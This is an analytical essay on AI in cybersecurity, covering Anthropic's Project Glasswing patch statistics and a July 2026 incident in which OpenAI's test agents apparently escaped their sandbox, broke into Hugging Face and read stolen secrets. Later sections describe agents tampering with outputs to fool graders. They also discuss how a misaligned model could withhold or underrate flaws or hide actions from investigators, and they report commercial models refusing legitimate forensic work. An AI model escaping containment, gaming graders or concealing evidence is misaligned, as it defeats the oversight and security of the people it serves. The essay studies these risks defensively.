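In software security, people can test much of what an AI tells them. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for instance to steal data or take over the machine, and a good report of one includes instructions for triggering it. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held this model back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The partners were to use it on their own software before attackers had a similar model.

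According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations were due to join from June, including some in power, water and healthcare. In October Anthropic merged the project with a programme for vetted security professionals, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

### From a finding to an installed patch

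Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It tracks the findings on a public dashboard. The model first produces a candidate, either a crash or a suspected vulnerability. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, decides whether it is a real flaw, rates its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. The maintainers make their own assessment, then write and release a patch. Some maintainers ask for the findings unchecked, so they don't have to wait for the firm but must sort out the false alarms themselves.

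A released patch protects only the users who install it, and many products contain their own copy of the code, which their makers have to update separately. The dashboard counts all the patches that maintainers have released, but it doesn't track whether users install them or product makers update their copies.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gives the first full set of figures. By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 serious ones, and considered the model less prone to false alarms than human testers. Outsiders can't check these totals because the partners keep the details secret while they work on fixes.

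Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly always from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

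Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. The usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before it is made public had barely begun, some maintainers issue fixes without announcing them, and many were already overloaded. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks. That average presumably covers only bugs that already had a patch, so the true figure is probably longer.

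Companies fixed their own code much faster. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that was weaker at this work than Mythos Preview, so a better model can't explain the speed. Anthropic attributes it to companies' staff being able to change their own code directly, whereas an open-source fix usually requires a confidential report and depends on a volunteer's spare time. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't give severities for the 2,100 vulnerabilities. It still suggests that adaptation time depended mainly on who had the authority and paid hours to make repairs, which fits the earlier arithmetic about slow stages.

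### The November count and VulnCheck's reading of it

The table compares the dashboard's figures on two dates for flaws of every severity in open-source code. The May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
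| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Over these 164 days, the models produced about 91 new candidate flaws a day, while maintainers released about three patches a day. By November, Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws. At about three patches a day, fixing the other 4,458 would take nearly four years. That estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and some will be false alarms.

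VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of findings the company has reported or plans to report. Only 217 entries were marked "fixed", while 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Since early September, total findings had grown by almost 12,000 and fixes by 15. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its researcher Patrick Garrity wrote the post.

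There is a good case that 217 is an undercount. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that the dashboard lists 629 patched flaws, including the 217 that VulnCheck reports. The ledger also seems to omit recent patches. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202. Since then, the dashboard's count has risen by 208 and VulnCheck's by 15. VulnCheck had itself found 442 CVEs, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities, that credit Anthropic. A CVE doesn't prove that a patch exists, but so many of them make 217 look low.

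Neither count includes vulnerabilities that companies fix in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than VulnCheck counts for the whole open-source effort.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck also appears to misread these duplicates, taking them as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. It has better reason to doubt the dashboard's November figure that 94.2% of findings are real. That rate covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and includes as real findings both duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Even with 629 patches, most reported flaws are still open.

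### How much the new model added

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much Mythos improved at finding them in practice.

Other evidence fits that verdict. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source code by February, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Mozilla's 271 fixes were over ten times as many as it had made with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, but some of that increase may have come from extra effort by Mozilla rather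 than from the better model.

The ability to exploit flaws helps defenders show that a flaw is real, but it helps attackers more directly. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, ordinary progress would have produced the same ability by about November 2026. Defenders with early access had a lead of roughly seven months, and open-source maintainers patched those 629 flaws in that time.

### What the reports cost maintainers

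Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that its seven-person security team was getting three or four reports a week, few of them about real vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) recorded in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that about ten reports arrived each day for several days that month, roughly 20 times the earlier rate. They came from many people and tools, and Anthropic's were only one source.

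Better AI has made vulnerability reports harder to dismiss. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that maintainers used to receive mostly worthless AI-generated reports and now receive many good ones. They could delete the worthless reports quickly, but they have to work through plausible ones. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures so that they had time to write patches.

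The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused its handling of security reports from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, says it was following the example of curl's "Summer of Bliss", a break earlier in the year. Unpaid volunteers do most of this work in JavaScript projects, and the foundation had published 146 CVEs by late October, compared with three in all of 2025. No emergency came up during the pause, which is reassuring but is weak evidence of what would happen during a longer one.

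Stenberg (2026) then announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that, from 26 October, the curl team would start handling flaws of low or medium severity in public and keep only the serious ones private. This lets outsiders help assess and fix the minor flaws, but it also shows those flaws to attackers before a patch exists. He described the key maintainers as overloaded and the change as a matter of survival.

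To address its shortage of reviewers, Anthropic offered OSS Scanner, a free service that projects can ask to search their code. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. According to VulnCheck, of the 34 Anthropic reports that curl had published by early November, its maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones, and not yet assessed the other nine. Checking reports still takes people, and when a project doesn't have enough of them, sending it unchecked reports only moves the backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers.

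In November GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, and its parent company Microsoft described a pilot of the opposite approach. The pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model made the first search and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven researchers then spent about two days per project confirming each problem and working out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached official releases.

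That is 56%, compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. The six projects had received grants from a GitHub security fund, so they may have been better prepared than most. Still, the time saving is plausible. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that just reading and understanding an ordinary report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, ten reports a day would take five to ten hours.

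Microsoft had a similar result with Linux. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counts 38 accepted fixes from 59 reports. Careful checking seems to get more of the reported flaws fixed, though it limits how many anyone can report.

### Whether a known flaw without a patch makes anyone safer

Finding a flaw reduces risk only if someone then acts on it. Suppose attackers working at a steady rate have a 20% chance of discovering a particular flaw within a year. If users install a patch after one month, the chance that attackers find the flaw before then is about 2%. If the report waits in a queue all year, the chance is still 20%, and the report might also leak. Society is then slightly worse off than if nobody had looked, unless someone who knows about the flaw can take another precaution, such as switching off the affected feature.

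Now suppose the attackers get a model as good as the defenders' and their chance rises to 60%. Patching within a month lowers it to about 7%, a far larger benefit than before, but each month a flaw waits for a patch is also more dangerous. So the case for searching early is strong when attackers are about to gain the same ability, provided flaws are fixed as fast as they are found.

Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had independently patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, and attackers with similar tools could presumably find some of the same flaws. So far they seem to have exploited few of them. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 vulnerabilities with CVEs. That may be because many of the flaws were of little use to attackers, patches came in time, or attacks went unnoticed.

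A flaw in Brotli, a Google compression library, shows how much can go wrong after a flaw is found. OpenAI found it in February 2026, and a code change blocked it. *Brotli's "harmless" bug just became an RCE affecting half the internet* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that nobody labelled the change as a security fix, so no release followed for eight months. OpenNET's *Критическая уязвимость в декодировщике Brotli* (2026) reports that fixed versions came out on 22 October, and that someone had a working attack under laboratory conditions the same day. A security company later recorded an attack on an ordinary installation.

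Microsoft and the maintainers of Node.js and several Python packages patched their products within days, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Node2Shell*. Other products may take much longer to patch. OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026) explains that developers had copied the code into databases, font software and many other products, and each copy needs its own repair. A released patch shows attackers where to look, so users who are slow to install it can be in more danger after the release than before.

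Anthropic is nevertheless shortening its deadlines. For reports made from 1 January 2027, it will aim to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days. Under the policy, Anthropic will also try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. Shorter deadlines make sense if rivals will soon find the same flaws, but if a project is overloaded, they may only let attackers read about an unfixed flaw sooner.

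### What a misaligned model could hide

If Mythos Preview or a successor were misaligned, people could still use its bug reports. Each entry in Anthropic's ledger contains a digital fingerprint of a finding's details, which include the steps for reproducing the flaw and a program that demonstrates it. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can confirm that they match the fingerprint. A maintainer who has the report can run the program on an isolated machine and see whether the software fails. The result doesn't depend on the model's motives, so a reproducible bug report is a good example of checkable output.

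Severity is harder to check, because it depends on how people use the software and what an attacker could reach. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%, according to Garrity's September analysis. Overrating a flaw wastes time, but underrating one would be more dangerous, because Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious, and 31,590 candidates had not yet had an outside review in November. A misaligned model could report a dangerous flaw accurately but rate it as minor, leaving it in the queue. The Brotli case shows that a missing security label can delay a fix for eight months even when nobody intends it.

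Withholding a flaw entirely would be even harder to notice. No one has a complete list of the flaws in a large program, so results that omit one look the same as complete results.

CyberGym, an academic benchmark, measures how many known software flaws a model finds. The best models now find over 85%, up from under 20% at the start of 2025. But the benchmark has the same weaknesses as Davidson's comparison test, because deliberate misses are hard to distinguish from real failures and a model may recognise the test and behave differently.

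A better check is what other people find in code that the model has already searched. In the spring, Mythos Preview analyzed curl and reported five findings, one of which Stenberg's team confirmed as a vulnerability. In October, a new version of curl fixed 24 vulnerabilities, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. Newer code, better tools or a more thorough search could explain the difference, and there is no evidence that any Claude model withheld a flaw. But no one could tell from these numbers alone if one had. Withholding is risky for a model because many people search the same code with many tools. This protection is weaker for a company's private software, which few outsiders see, and it fails if the other searchers use models that miss the same flaws.

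Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches, and these patches need separate checks. Running the demonstration again shows whether a patch stops that attack, but not whether it opens another way in. Someone has to check for that by reading the code or, where feasible, proving mathematically that it behaves as intended.

Some defences work against flaws that nobody has reported. Anthropic advises network operators to use secure default settings, require more than a password to log in, and keep detailed logs. These measures would limit the damage from many withheld flaws as well as unpatched ones, and they don't depend on a model reporting flaws honestly.

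### What remains if the model is withdrawn

Patches that users have already installed keep working without the model that found the flaws. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models in June 2026, no repaired program became vulnerable again. The reports and the instructions for reproducing each flaw also remain available, so people can continue to work through the backlog. In this respect, AI-assisted patching creates less dependence than an AI system that has to monitor a network every hour.

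However, the benefit fades as software changes. New versions contain new flaws, and defenders who lost their model would find fewer of them, while attackers might still have models. The defenders would also have to write and check patches without AI. For now, people still do much of that work in open-source projects, which slows Glasswing but means that patching could continue at close to the old pace without the model.

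That fallback depends on a small number of people who may not stay. Stenberg reported in October that one member of curl's security team had stepped down. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that encrypts internet connections, will stop work on it from April 2027. Whatever their reasons for leaving, people with that experience take a long time to replace, and large numbers of AI reports make the job less attractive.

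Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in donations from the company to open-source security organisations and a new $35 million fund of Claude credits. The credits pay for more use of the model, which can speed up the work while the model is available, but only the donations can pay people who would still be there without it.

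## The Hugging Face breach: using AI to investigate an attack by AI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running commands and acting on the results. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Nobody was directing them. Hugging Face's security team used AI both to detect the intrusion and to investigate it. The team had to work quickly, and it did not know whose model was behind the attack.

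### The response at Hugging Face

A large platform's servers record far more unusual events than people can read. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). Several signals taken together revealed the break-in.

The system detected the attack but did not alert people urgently enough. Two summaries of Hugging Face's later technical timeline differ on why. In noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the cause is a failure to connect the signals during the attack. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the system did connect them but did not rate the resulting alert as critical or page the staff on call. Hatagale's version fits the July disclosure better, though in both, the alert's rating was too low. Hugging Face has since changed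 its system so that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

It probably mattered that the attack began on a weekend. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face's disclosure, dated Thursday, places the detection and response "earlier this week", so staff may not have begun to respond until Monday. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that Monday, about 46 hours after the first command, when the team had already cut off network access. An alert to on-call staff on Saturday evening might have let them stop the agents before they controlled much.

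The team also had to find out what the agents had done, which meant giving a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. It first tried commercial models that run on their developers' servers. Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work", according to Hugging Face (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Their safeguards couldn't tell investigators from attackers, and Cybersecurity News points out that a prompt can't reliably distinguish them, since both may paste in the same attack program. OpenAI had turned off some of its agents' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the attacking agents worked without the restrictions that slowed the defenders.

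The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Agents using the model analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the order of the attack, list the credentials (passwords and digital keys) it had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Long extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* put the number of actions at about 17,600. At one minute per action, one person would need 293 hours to read them all, or more than seven weeks of full-time work. A team of seven would need about a week. The claimed time saving is therefore plausible, although Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and benefits when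 people think well of them.

Most of the time savings came late. The agents had used an outside server as their base, and Hugging Face retrieved records from it only during the operation to stop them. Fast analysis therefore helped mainly with the clean-up, so it counts as a remedy in Bernardi and colleagues' terms. It could not make up for the time lost over the weekend.

Parts of the clean-up also still took a lot of work. The agents had scattered code from their test across the servers, and much of it looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of a news report from The Register, says the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about. The team rebuilt around a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

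### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the breach. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking test and found that the agents were using the shared service both to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. They may have tolerated the activity because a test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking.

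The agents' heavy use crashed the service late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not yet aware of the message board or its importance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

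On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert about OpenAI's own systems came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the meantime the agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other stored secrets belonging to OpenAI.

On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it already had. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

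The main delays on both sides had different causes.

| Delay | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI's 27 June alert to taking the shared service offline | 8 days | Staff judged that the test could continue |
| From OpenAI's restart of the tests to its 19 July alert | 12 days | Monitoring did not catch what the agents were doing |
| From the first command at Hugging Face to the last recorded action | 46 hours | The system rated the alert too low to page anyone |
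| From Hugging Face's disclosure to the link with OpenAI | 4 days | The companies had not yet compared their evidence |
| From OpenAI's 19 July alert to stopping the first runs | 5.5 hours | Staff were still investigating |

The 12-day and 46-hour delays had mainly technical causes, though people had decided what to monitor, when to resume testing and which alerts should page someone. A better model would have done little to shorten the first delay, because the alert had reached people and they had understood much of it. Two companies identified the attacker by comparing credentials, not through AI analysis, and they could perhaps have made that comparison on 17 July.

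OpenAI has since extended a system in which one model reads another's written reasoning and looks for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But it made that estimate in hindsight, and the 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

A change to the rules may matter more. OpenAI now expects paged staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so under this rule the test should have stopped that day. The rule will also stop some harmless research, which gives staff a reason to dismiss alerts too readily. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

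### What the defenders could confirm

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards of a hosted model or used an open-weight model without any. If the model was open-weight, it could have been GLM-5.2, the same model Hugging Face used for its analysis. Hugging Face needed findings that would remain valid even if the model doing the analysis was unreliable.

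The team could confirm much of what happened by matching the records from the agents' outside base against logs from its own servers. An intruder might alter either set, but altering both so that they still agreed would be harder.

The agents had also scrambled and compressed much of the data they stole. According to noze, a simple text search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. GLM-5.2 worked out the scrambling method and found the key, which the agents had left in their own logs, and the team used them to recover the rest. GLM-5.2's answer is easy to check because an ordinary program can turn the data into readable text only with the right key.

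The team could then look up each recovered credential, revoke it, and test that it no longer worked. A dishonest model could not have made a revoked credential work again. The team also compared its published software packages with their known digital fingerprints and found no changes, and it used network records to rule out bulk copying from an internal database. All of this was either output the team could check or ordinary security work.

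Other organisations provided further checks. OpenAI found some of the same credentials in files its agents had stored elsewhere. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyses more than 500 items that the agents had left in public repositories. On 29 July Hugging Face revised its timeline to make clear that the agents had got in through an unsecured service run by a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and had not compromised Modal itself. There is no sign that GLM-5.2 caused the mistake, but one like it could send investigators to the wrong company.

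### If the analysing model had been compromised

A compromised model could do the most damage by withholding information, which these checks would mostly miss. Suppose the agents had stolen 200 credentials and the model listed only 190. The team could verify and revoke all 190, and the attackers could still get back in with one of the other ten.

The method GLM-5.2 found offers some protection against this. Once people have the key, they can run an ordinary decoding program over all the data and search the results themselves, without asking a model which parts matter. They can also see which data won't decode and so remains unexplained. Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of the agents' scrambled material, so some uncertainty remained.

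People can also read a random sample of the records. Of the roughly 17,600 actions, Hatagale counts 56 that took data out. Suppose a compromised model had labelled all 56 as harmless, and a person had checked 300 actions chosen at random. The sample would have had about a 62% chance of including at least one of the 56. If the model had hidden only five actions, the chance would drop to about 8%. As with Davidson's comparison test, a model that hid only a few important actions would usually escape detection.

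A compromised model could also describe a real foothold as a decoy, or attribute the break-in to the wrong flaw so that the team repaired something harmless and left the real flaw in place. Running the model locally kept the attack records away from outside companies, but if it could send data over the internet, it could still pass on the credentials it was reading.

Even an honest model can reach wrong conclusions if an attacker has tampered with the evidence. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, wrote for the security training organisation SANS that the logs were full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like rootkits. The agents did not produce this clutter to mislead anyone.

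Deliberate deception is also plausible. OpenAI reviewed the behaviour of the models involved and found that they had sometimes tampered with their outputs or printed misleading text to fool the programs grading their work. It found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. A model that investigates a breach reads the same sort of material as an automated grader, so it may fall for the same tricks. This is a good reason for people to read some of the original records, even when there are too many to read in full.

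The safest measures work even if the analysis has missed something. As a precaution, Hugging Face began replacing more credentials than those known to be stolen, and it rebuilt systems whenever it was in doubt. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee helped to write, lists mass replacement of credentials among the methods that worked, alongside AI-assisted reconstruction of the attack. Replacing every credential works even if the model's list of stolen ones is deliberately false. It also takes much more work than replacing only those on the list, and that extra work is roughly the burden on a society that can no longer trust its AI.

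The post-mortem also recommends scattering fake credentials around a network, which current agents struggle to tell from real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake credential, so an alert triggered by one needs little interpretation by a model or a person. If Hugging Face had planted enough of them, it might have received an alert that weekend that was hard to mistake for a minor one.

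The choice of investigating model matters most if the attack results from misalignment. A criminal can use a perfectly obedient model, and a defender could then use another copy of it without much worry. But if the attacking model has unwanted aims, a copy may share them and have a reason to withhold evidence. Hugging Face used a model from a different developer than the attackers' because Anthropic's models had refused, before anyone knew that OpenAI's were involved. If the team had used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers commercially, it would have been asking one of the attacking models to reconstruct the attack. The commercial version has more safeguards than the agents did, but both could share any flaw in what the model had learned.

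In its first public statement on its role, OpenAI says it has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work (OpenAI, 2026). That should help against ordinary criminals, but if OpenAI's agents escaped again, Hugging Face would still do better to investigate with someone else's model.

This was also a fairly easy test of whether defenders can cope with a misaligned model. The agents were trying to get test answers, and they left their encryption keys behind. Forlini reports that they ran destructive commands to the cloud systems only in a simulation mode. A model trying to take control would presumably do more to mislead investigators and might well try to disable their tools.

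### What a tested fallback costs

Hugging Face concluded that defenders should choose and vet a capable model they can run on their own machines, and have it ready before an incident. They would not be locked out of such a model in the middle of an investigation, and stolen credentials in the logs would stay on their systems. The advice supports Buterin's case for locally run AI. A local model would also keep working if a government cut off access to hosted ones, as the United States had done in June.

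Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it shared what it had learned with the companies concerned. The refusals that hindered its investigation also block some people who want to improve attack code. But Hugging Face could only get around them because a capable open-weight model was available, and attackers can download the same model. Anyone who wants defenders to have this fallback has to accept that risk or find another way to provide it.

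Developers could instead give known defenders fewer restrictions. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes for this, but the programmes often cover only some of their models. An organisation would also need to join before an attack. In Lee's view, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia recommends using both kinds of model, depending on the job, and notes that many investigations can switch between them. DeGrazia teaches a course on local models, but this advice is fairly moderate and would leave an organisation with two ways to do the work.

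Hugging Face improvised its fallback during the incident more easily than most organisations could have, because it had the necessary hardware and staff who work with open models every day. The model it used, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. Hugging Face ran a compressed version that stores most of them in about four bits each, so the parameters alone need around 372 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has.

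Readers raised this problem in the comments under the disclosure. One asked whether a small organisation could make do with a 27-billion-parameter model, which would need less than 14 gigabytes at the same compression, or was helpless without an expensive server. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers and that this "does not cost a fortune". Each has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the model should fit, but it would run much more slowly than on a large server. Neither reader reported trying either setup on an attack of this size.

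Besides providing the hardware, an organisation has to install the model, connect it to its logs, and test it again whenever the model or the logs change. A sensible test would be to give the model records from an old attack that is already understood, then check how much it finds and whether it refuses to help. The July attack would make good test material, although newer models may have learned the answers from published accounts. A good score would show that the model is competent, but it would be little evidence that the model would be honest about an attack by a copy of itself.

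Small organisations could share the expense by paying a security firm to keep a tested model and trained investigators ready. That would probably be enough for ordinary break-ins, which come one at a time. But if a single flaw let attackers into 50 of the firm's clients on the same weekend, a firm that could handle two investigations at once would have to keep 48 clients waiting.

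## What happened when access to AI was cut off

When hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its breach, the company switched to another model. Two government orders, in Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026, each cut off many people's access to AI systems at once. These orders are useful tests of dependence because users did not choose when to stop, and researchers can compare them with people who kept access.

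### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after responding to the authority. Developers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare their work with that of Italian developers through GitHub's public records, which show who changed which code and when.

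In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) report that Italian users' output fell by around 50% for two working days after the block and then recovered. They compared about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. To remove anything that affected all three countries, they subtracted the change in Austrian and French output from the change in Italian output over the same days.

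That figure covers only releases, the packaged versions of a program that developers offer for download, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day 2.4% of those users published a release, and the block lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did users who listed no organisation.

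Many Italians looked for ways around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google's 0-to-100 index of VPN searches was 52 points higher in Italy than trends elsewhere in the EU would predict. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9% over the week. The economists thought time spent on these workarounds had probably caused the brief fall in releases.

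Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaces this analysis with a larger one and no longer reports the 50% fall. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group, and looks at four working days on each side of the block. They found no significant overall change in output, except that Italian users were about a third less likely to close an issue (mark a reported problem as resolved). Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the block, and projects accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that took them a long time to correct, or it may have distracted them.

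In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. Output in Italy was 6.4% lower while access to AI was blocked there. Among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it was 15.2% lower and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. Output did not fall significantly among more experienced users.

The longer period does not fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues already find overall output about 8% lower in the first week. They measure how much people did, whereas the 2024 paper mainly records whether people did anything on a given day. The two papers also define beginners differently. It is hard to say whether developers were adjusting, because the drop in output had almost disappeared by the third week but was back to about 7% in the fourth.

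All these figures are averages that include developers who never used ChatGPT. If one in five used it and the rest carried on as before, a 6.4% fall overall would mean a 32% fall among users. If some users got around the block, the fall among those who lost access would be larger still. But ChatGPT was only four months old, so nobody had had time to forget how to program without it. We can therefore infer little from Italy's experience about a society that has used AI for ten years.

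### The US order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was a letter requiring a licence for any such access, even by Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it to identify software vulnerabilities.

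Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to disable them.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reports that several accounts describe the June order as the first export control aimed at particular AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) contrasts it with earlier US limits on exporting encryption, which the government largely abandoned by 2000 after the knowledge had spread through publications and open-source software. The June order worked within hours because it restricted access to a running service and customers had no copy to fall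 back on.

Some defenders lost access too. Around 200 organisations in Project Glasswing had been using the earlier Mythos Preview, and some kept it. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, citing Bloomberg, lists the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco among those that kept access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join but learned that it would no longer get access. Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reports that the Korean government and Korean companies had to stop taking part.

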